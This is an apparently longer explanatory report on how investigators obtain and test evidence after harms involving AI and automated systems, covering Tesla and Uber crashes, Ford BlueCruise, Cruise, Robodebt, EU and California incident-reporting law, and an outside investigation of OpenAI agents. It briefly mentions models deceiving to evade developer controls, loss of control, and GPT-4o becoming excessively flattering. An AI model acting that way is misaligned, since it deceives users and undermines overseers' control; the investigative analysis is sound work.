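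A matching hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. It doesn't show that an exported log was complete, or that a particular model was running when the harm occurred. For example, a vendor could in good faith hand over its June model for an investigation of harm that happened in March. The investigator would then have the wrong model, even with a matching hash and an unbroken chain of custody.

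This can easily happen when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor can replace it without telling customers. The name in the integrator's settings may stay the same while pointing to a newer version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it. The AI Act does not yet define such a record. Without one, an investigator can piece together a weaker substitute from the vendor's release notes, the integrator's deployment records and any version number the service returned with its output.

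The versions of other components matter as well as the model's. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's explanation that someone had modified the system prompt. An investigator who had preserved only the weights would have missed that cause.

### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

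On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle and struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within moments of a fatal crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packaged its data about the collision into a "snapshot" and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. But when the victims' side began requesting crash data in May 2023, Tesla produced camera video and diagnostic logs and said it had no snapshot.

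The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts Tesla's explanation that it had searched its index for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer and for the trip number. Tesla found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the package. It later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. A failed index search shows only that the index has no matching entry, so an investigator who is told that data does not exist should ask where the company looked, which identifiers it used, and whether the device kept its own record of what it sent.

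In August 2024 the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A consultant for the victims, who posts online as greentheonly, objected because this could start automatic processes, including software updates, that might overwrite the data marked for deletion. According to Electrek (2025), the court allowed forensic engineers to make a bit-for-bit copy of the computer's memory instead, which would include deleted data that had not yet been overwritten. Greentheonly found the key data within minutes of opening the copy, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

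The data had probably already survived one risky examination. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding contrary evidence, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, advises making sure that "nobody touches the computer" after a serious Tesla crash.

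The victims' side used the recovered data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, just under two seconds away at a steady 62 mph, and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, about 1.3 seconds away at that speed. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The data settled what the system had detected, but the jury still had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore.

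In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. The victims' lawyers had accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of that, but she made the company pay for recovering the data. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to vacate the award, and it lists the appeal as pending.

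### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Police could keep the Tesla's computers in storage, but nobody can seize a vendor's data centre in the same way, so outsiders depend on the vendor to keep the right version of the system. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which partly addresses this, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so wrongly suspending someone's housing benefit might qualify even without physical injury.

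After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities first. The provider does not need their permission, so an authority that wants the original version has to ask for a copy quickly. The wording also leaves unclear whether the rule covers a routine update that happens to replace the faulty version.

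Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the act's general timetable, but it is less clear whom it binds today. The requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed, so a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The delay also affects the duty to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a period that would have covered the man's suspension in March and his eviction in May. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

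California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
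- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A wrongly suspended benefit is none of these. Unlike EU law, the law also does not limit altering the system, so an investigator in California would need a court order or the developer's agreement to have an old version preserved.

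### Which records can test which cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups: how its makers built it, the situation it was in, and errors in how it handled the task. They define these errors as observable mistakes, such as overlooking part of an email, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The table adapts their list of records to the parties in this kind of investigation.

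| Suspected cause | Records that test it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or poisoned training data | Training and feedback data, change logs, earlier and later weights | Vendor |
| Bad standing instructions | Every version of the system prompt, with dates | Integrator, sometimes the vendor |
| False or malicious retrieved entry | Logged context window, dated copy of the retrieval store | Integrator or deployer |
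| Fault in the software around the model | Inputs and outputs of each component, code changes | Integrator |
| Faulty or insecure tool | Tool version, permissions, error messages, its state before and after | Integrator or the tool's supplier |
| Model misread information it had | Complete input, output and reasoning trace | Vendor or integrator |

Even full records may not isolate a cause. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company had all its own records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator who tested each change separately could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

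Access also determines what an investigator can do at each stage. This table condenses Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme:

| Stage | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, settings, logs | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool records | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Hashed copies of weights and data | Dated copies of logs, store and settings | Transcripts, times and the reported version |
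| Analysis | Comparing versions; tracing an output to training examples | Matching logs; re-running the parts within reach | Probing from outside; building a substitute model |
| Reporting | Detailed causal account that others can check | Partial reconstruction with stated probabilities | Description of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The vendor traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm using the assistant finds that the suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator, working from outside, can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence in these findings as high, medium and low, respectively.

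Better access does not always give a better answer, though. They warn that methods for tracing an output to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In the housing case, a vendor with the weights but no record of the input could not say what score the man received. An integrator with the complete input and permission to run the March version might learn more without seeing the weights.

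### Re-running the system with one thing changed

A counterfactual re-run tests a suspected cause directly. The investigator runs the preserved system on the original input, changes one thing, runs it again and compares the outputs.

Suppose the vendor's model in the housing case is a language model, and the parties have kept the March version, the settings and the man's record. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same record can produce different scores. A harmful output is a score above the threshold of 80, and the suspect database entry is the other person's wages. The system gives a harmful score in 90 of 100 runs with that entry in the record, and in 12 of 100 without it.

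Another hundred runs would give slightly different figures. The 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, is about 83% to 94% with the entry and about 7% to 20% without it. (For a share p of n runs, its ends are [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96.) The two ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

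A single re-run would have been almost useless as evidence. Even with the wrong wages in the record, the system gives a harmless score one time in ten. If the vendor ran the claim once, got a score of 60 and announced that the model worked properly, that run could have been one of the harmless ones. Fixing the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices, may make the output repeatable, but unless the vendor uses the seed from March, it will only repeat one of many possible results.

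The investigator also has to remove the entry completely. The integrator's software may have added the wages to a total elsewhere in the record, or the retrieval store's index may still hold a copy after someone deletes the original. If the model still receives the wages by another route, the re-run will understate their effect.

If done properly, the re-run shows that the wrong entry made a harmful score much more likely in this version of the system, with these settings. It does not show that the model malfunctioned, because a model designed to detect undeclared income should respond to undeclared wages, and the error may lie with whoever matched the wages to the wrong man. It also cannot show whether his score in March would have been above 80 without the wrong entry.

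Rerunning the model, however many times, also cannot show why the officer made the decision. The officer may have acted on a tip-off, or may have seen the wages in the file and become suspicious without any help from the model. In the second case, the man would have kept his benefit if the entry had been corrected, but not if the model had been removed. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the officer saw and did.

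The comparison doesn't work if the model version has changed. Suppose the vendor has retired the March version and offers the June one, which gives a harmful score in 15 of 100 runs with the entry and 12 of 100 without it. The vendor could not conclude from this that the entry hardly mattered in March, because it may have fixed the model in April. A large difference would be just as unreliable, because the June version might react to the entry more strongly than the March version did. The same problem arises if the system prompt, the retrieval store or the software that prepares the input has changed.

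An investigator who doubts that the model on offer is the version used in March can test it on other claims. If the vendor kept the scores that 200 other people received that month, the investigator can run their original records through the model and compare the results. A clear mismatch shows that something has changed. A close match makes it more likely that the versions are identical but doesn't prove it, since two versions can agree on ordinary claims and disagree on an unusual one.

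### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

Investigators can lack the right model even when they work inside the company that made it. After a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

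OpenAI supplied the records and decided which dates were in scope. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had planned two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to clarify how it had assembled the data and to provide a fuller set. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

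The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the security breach were out of scope. OpenAI published its own report, which the researchers did not see beforehand or verify.

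OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, while the researchers' private report had more than 100. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

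These terms gave outsiders far more access than a black-box test would have, and OpenAI widened the data when they pointed out gaps. But the outsiders could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so they could not change one condition and see whether that model behaved differently. The Decoder reports that for a full investigation of root causes, METR wants the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. METR would also find it helpful to remove parts of the training data and study the effect on behaviour. That would extend the counterfactual re-run to the model's training, but someone would have to repeat at least some of the training for each part removed.

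## How US crash investigators get and use a manufacturer's data

OpenAI could set the terms of METR's visit because METR had no legal power to insist on better ones. The NTSB has that power over carmakers, but it often cannot read a car's data without the manufacturer's engineers, so it includes them in the fact-finding and tries to keep the company's interests out of the conclusions. The NTSB can only make recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, can seek recalls (Fortune, 2024).

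### From subpoena to probable cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates only a small share of fatal road crashes, often ones that raise a wider safety question. The lead investigator names the parties to the investigation, companies and agencies whose staff or products played a part in the crash and that can lend technical experts. After a Ford using the company's BlueCruise system hit a stopped car in San Antonio in 2024, the NTSB named Ford and the city's police department as parties. The parties' experts collect facts in working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator.

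No party may send a lawyer, an insurer or anyone representing people who claim damages. The experts a party sends sign a statement that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, although their company may later use what they learn in court. This rule keeps a meeting about brake data from turning into a deposition, but it also excludes a bereaved family's lawyers, who have the strongest reason to challenge the company's engineers.

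Even with its subpoena power, the board may wait a long time for records. The Ford driver in San Antonio had a second phone with an internet-based number. To get its records, investigators emailed Google, which owned the number, and sent several subpoena requests. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Google had supplied nothing by the date of the report, two years after the crash.

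Investigators can read material even if the company claims it is a trade secret. The company marks what it considers secret, and the board normally keeps that material from the public. The board can publish it to protect health or safety, usually after telling the company and hearing its objections.

Before the NTSB reaches its conclusions, it opens a public docket with factual reports, interviews and vehicle data. Parties can check the facts for errors and submit their own proposed findings, but only NTSB staff write the analysis. The board's members then vote on the probable cause and recommendations at a public meeting, as Strong describes in *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*.

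Federal law forbids anyone to use a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Courts generally admit the investigators' factual reports, which contain the measurements but not the board's conclusions. The ban gives a company less reason to treat the investigation as preparation for a trial. But victims who sue have to prove the cause again with their own experts, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

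### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla was a party to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation and had agreed not to release information without the board's approval. A week after the crash, Tesla announced that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the collision, and that he had received several warnings earlier in the drive.

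In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information that the board had not yet checked. Tesla replied that it had withdrawn because the party agreement would have stopped it from speaking publicly for more than a year.

Tesla's statement was accurate but incomplete, and a reader who knew only that version would probably have blamed the driver alone. In its preliminary report in June, the board said the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash. It also said the car detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds and sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three.

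Tesla could no longer take part in the working groups, but the board could still demand its data and continued the investigation. In 2020 the board attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car out of its lane and to Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. A company that is removed mainly loses the chance to check the facts and explain its own system, so the threat of removal is most effective against companies that want to do so.

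### The Uber crash in Tempe

Five days before Huang's death, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system that used machine learning to recognise objects. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the system's records.

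| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Path it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | No response |
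| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ended; the system began a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert |
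| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator turned the wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 45 mph and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had detected her early enough to stop. *Blind Spot*, a technical account of the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking each time it changed her classification, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

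Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber officials said Volvo's systems were not compatible with Uber's at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Their radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

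Volvo later simulated what its emergency braking would have done in 20 variations of the crash. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is strong evidence that the disabled braking mattered, but it would imply an 85% chance of her escaping unhurt only if the 20 variations were equally likely, which nobody had established. Volvo also had a commercial interest in showing that its braking worked. The board was more cautious in its formal finding that disabling the braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

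Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also gave investigators its own simulation and told them its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That shows a better design was possible by 2019, but not whether Uber could have built one by March 2018.

### Software, operator and company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so under the but-for test her distraction probably made a difference.

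The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

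The probable-cause statement does not list the software as a separate cause. The board addressed the software's errors in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of the system's known limits, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly or predict her path. This makes sense for an experimental system, since Uber expected failures and had put a person in the car to catch them. But anyone who read only the probable cause could miss how badly the software had performed. Investigators who use the four causal questions avoid that problem because they have to describe what the system did before ranking the causes.

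Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise system steers the car and controls its speed, and on approved highways the driver can let go of the wheel. The driver must still watch the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. On 31 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on two crashes involving 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode.

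| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph; the limit was 70 | 72.4 mph; the limit was 45, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota |
| Who died | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota |
| State of the Ford's driver | Looking at the navigation screen; no signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal standard of 0.08; cannabis in her blood; probably using a phone |
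| How the camera system rated the driver in the last five seconds | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design so that cars would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. Emergency braking is a separate system and needs high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 when braking required 5.

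The camera system failed in a different way in each car. It warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for about one second in all, and received no warning. The Philadelphia driver seems to have held her phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

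The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver failed to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". It listed two contributing factors, the system's inability to detect the Honda and respond, and the position of the Honda, whose driver had a very high blood alcohol level. In the Philadelphia crash, it cited the driver's impairment and distraction, and her overreliance on and "misuse" of the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which let her drive that fast.

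### The case for and against relying on Ford's engineers

Ford's engineers had a stake in those findings and supplied much of the evidence. Working with the company that made the driver-monitoring system, they retrieved and decrypted its camera data with a tool that was not on sale. They also interviewed the San Antonio driver two weeks after the crash and gave the board their notes. When the board asked to interview him, he declined through his lawyer.

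In a 1999 study of air crash investigations, commissioned by the board, the RAND Corporation warned that a company that expects to be sued has a conflict of interest when it helps establish the facts. Even without lying, an engineer may stress one explanation or leave out a data field that nobody outside the company knows about.

The argument for involving Ford anyway is that nobody else could have read the data. The NTSB says that without Ford's support, neither its investigators nor the local police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The police could read the airbag modules, which record speed and braking, but not whether BlueCruise was engaged. Excluding Ford would have made the investigation more independent, but it would have left investigators with much less evidence.

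Investigators' dependence on the manufacturer matters less when they can check what the company tells them, as they sometimes could in the San Antonio case. The car's main BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might explain this. Police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had power. The board did not accept Ford's suggestion and left the reason undetermined.

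In the Philadelphia case, investigators tested the camera themselves. They put a man in another Mach-E, matched his position to the driver's and had him look at a phone held where the driver had held hers. The system repeatedly classified him as looking through the windshield. The test needed only a similar car and a phone, and it did not rely on Ford's account of how the camera worked.

Design choices are harder to check. The board had Ford's explanation of why its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed. Testing another car could confirm that behavior but could not show whether Ford had considered a safer alternative. Investigators would need internal emails, test results and rejected proposals to find that out. NHTSA has separate statutory powers to get such records, and it used them to require numbered answers and documents from Ford in its own investigation of an alleged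 BlueCruise defect.

A rule on what cars must record would reduce investigators' dependence on manufacturers. The United States has no such rule for cars with partial automation. The NTSB found that without one, critical information remains "inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators, regulators and even carmakers. It had asked for common data requirements in 2017. NHTSA planned to consider adding automation data to its rules on crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022, and these must capture the state of accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

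Poor recording also hides crashes. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, largely because its cars send crash data back to the company. In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026), the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warns that these numbers do not mean Tesla's system is worse than others, as Tesla is much better at reporting.

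### Is "overreliance" about the driver or the design?

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The board found no pre-existing mechanical defects in either car, and the driving system mostly behaved as Ford had designed it to. But the blank module in San Antonio looks like an equipment failure, even if it played no part in causing the crash. The board also criticised the system's design, which can contribute to a death even when the system works as intended.

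In a fuller statement to CarPro, Ford called alcohol impairment a key factor in both crashes. That is fair for the Philadelphia crash, where prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. In the San Antonio crash, the evidence of drinking was about the man in the stopped Honda, not the driver using BlueCruise.

The board uses "overreliance" to describe a driver's behaviour when they operate an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations it was not designed for. But it interviewed neither driver, so it had to infer what they had been relying on. In San Antonio it cited the driver's glances, two earlier alerts and his knowledge of the system. In Philadelphia it cited an earlier alert and the way the driver seems to have held her phone. People also look at screens and phones in ordinary cars, so these facts alone cannot show that either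 driver would have watched the road without BlueCruise.

The evidence for that comes mainly from other drivers. Several studies cited by the NTSB found that when partial automation is on, people use phones and screens more and look away from the road for longer. Advertising may encourage this. At the board's meeting, according to Funk, Homendy played a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

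If this behaviour is common, a carmaker can foresee it and design for it. The board took that approach in its six new recommendations. It asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation for better monitoring, crash data and limits on speed, and did not ask drivers to pay more attention.

So the word combines a claim about what the driver did with a claim that a better design would have prevented it. The second claim needs its own evidence, and in San Antonio that evidence is mixed. The car alerted the driver to look at the road eight seconds before impact, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. Ford's system escalates its warnings and eventually brakes if a driver keeps looking away, but he looked away only briefly each time, so the timer kept restarting. A system that added up those glances might have warned him again or slowed the car, though nobody can say whether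 another warning would have worked better than the last.

In the Philadelphia crash, the design question is mostly about speed. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The stopped Hyundai was visible from at least 524 feet away, if no other vehicle blocked the view. That gave the Ford's driver about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. If Ford had made the feature compulsory but kept the 20 mph allowance, she could still have driven at 65 mph, gaining only about half a second.

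The finding against Ford is therefore much stronger if "inadequate integration" covers both the generous allowance and the missing requirement. The board concluded that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. Emergency braking does not depend on the driver's attention, so a lower speed could have mattered even though an impaired driver looking at her phone might have missed the Hyundai at any speed.

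### What Cruise left out

The agency that received Ford's crash data could remove the modules from the cars and compare them. After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, regulators at first depended on what Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, chose to tell them. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

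Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that the staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems disrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but did not find that the staff had intended to mislead the officials.

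California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it initially saw only the first part of the video, learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video on 3 October. Cruise's early written crash reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
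| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine under an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California, and it soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

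The recording contained the missing fact, and Cruise kept it from officials without claiming a trade secret or deleting anything. Officials could have asked for a copy of the whole file instead of watching it on a call, and for a written account of what the car did between first touching the woman and its final stop.

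## How the Robodebt Royal Commission got government papers

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula and no machine learning. Anyone who knew the formula could work out its effect by hand, whereas regulators needed Cruise's video to learn what its robotaxi had done. It was much harder to find out who in government had known that the formula was unlawful, and when, because the evidence was in cabinet papers and legal advice.

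### The averaging formula

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the two. DHS spread a person's annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights and checked the average against what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove their report was right. If they didn't, DHS demanded repayment of part of the benefit.

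Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly reports no earnings. The formula spreads the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned an undeclared A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. The debt would usually be smaller than that, since DHS could reclaim no more than the benefit it had paid. The formula would be correct for someone who really did earn A$1,000 every fortnight.

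Few of the people it targeted were in that position. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), DHS found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, though that figure doesn't show how large the differences were. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence of a steady income. Under Robodebt they used it on people who hadn't replied, and in a 2015 pilot about 60% of people didn't reply.

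An investigator can therefore work out the system's causal role from the rule and a person's payslips, without needing anyone to preserve or re-run a model. With the payslips, the investigator can calculate both the correct debt and the averaged one, and the difference is the formula's contribution. The investigator still has to check that DHS used averaging in that person's case, because it did so for only 52% to 66% of debts in the scheme's last three financial years.

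### Early warnings about the law

A second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for benefits law. In 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a DSS official strongly advised a deputy secretary against the proposal. The following month Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief known as the Executive Minute, which indicated that the plan would need new legislation.

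By the time the proposal reached a cabinet committee on 25 March 2015, officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging. The final text included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal, and DHS began raising debts that July without obtaining its own legal advice.

Anyone who read those papers in order would have seen the warning disappear. For years almost nobody outside government could.

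### Justin Warren's request

On 14 January 2017 Justin Warren, an IT expert, asked DHS for papers on the scheme's business case and expected savings. According to the judgment in his later court case, *Warren v Chief Executive Officer, Services Australia* (McElwaine, 2023), DHS identified 13 documents in May and refused to release any of them. It relied mainly on section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts cabinet documents whatever they contain.

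Warren appealed to the Information Commissioner, who took two and a half years to overturn parts of the refusal. Eight days later, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. The department, by then renamed Services Australia, still challenged the Commissioner's decision, trying to keep papers about the abandoned method secret.

At the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the agency supported its case with a sworn statement that neither Warren nor his lawyers could read in full. Its barrister argued that the statement was "even more sensitive" than the documents in dispute. In December 2022 the tribunal ruled that ten of the documents were exempt, and Warren went to the Federal Court.

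By November 2023 the Royal Commission had reported, and McElwaine refused to suppress supporting papers that the agency had already partly disclosed to the Commission. He protected only the passages that would have revealed the documents Warren was still seeking, because releasing them would have made the appeal pointless. Almost seven years after his request, Warren was still waiting for a final ruling.

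### Legal advice that nobody finished

Some advice stayed hidden because officials left it in draft. In July 2018 DSS staff who doubted that averaging was lawful commissioned an opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm emailed a draft on 14 August and DSS paid the invoice, but nobody got the advice finalised or briefed the minister. One of the officials who requested it put all the department's legal advice on Robodebt in a folder for her manager and was still chasing the matter in December. The government was still raising debts more than a year after the draft arrived.

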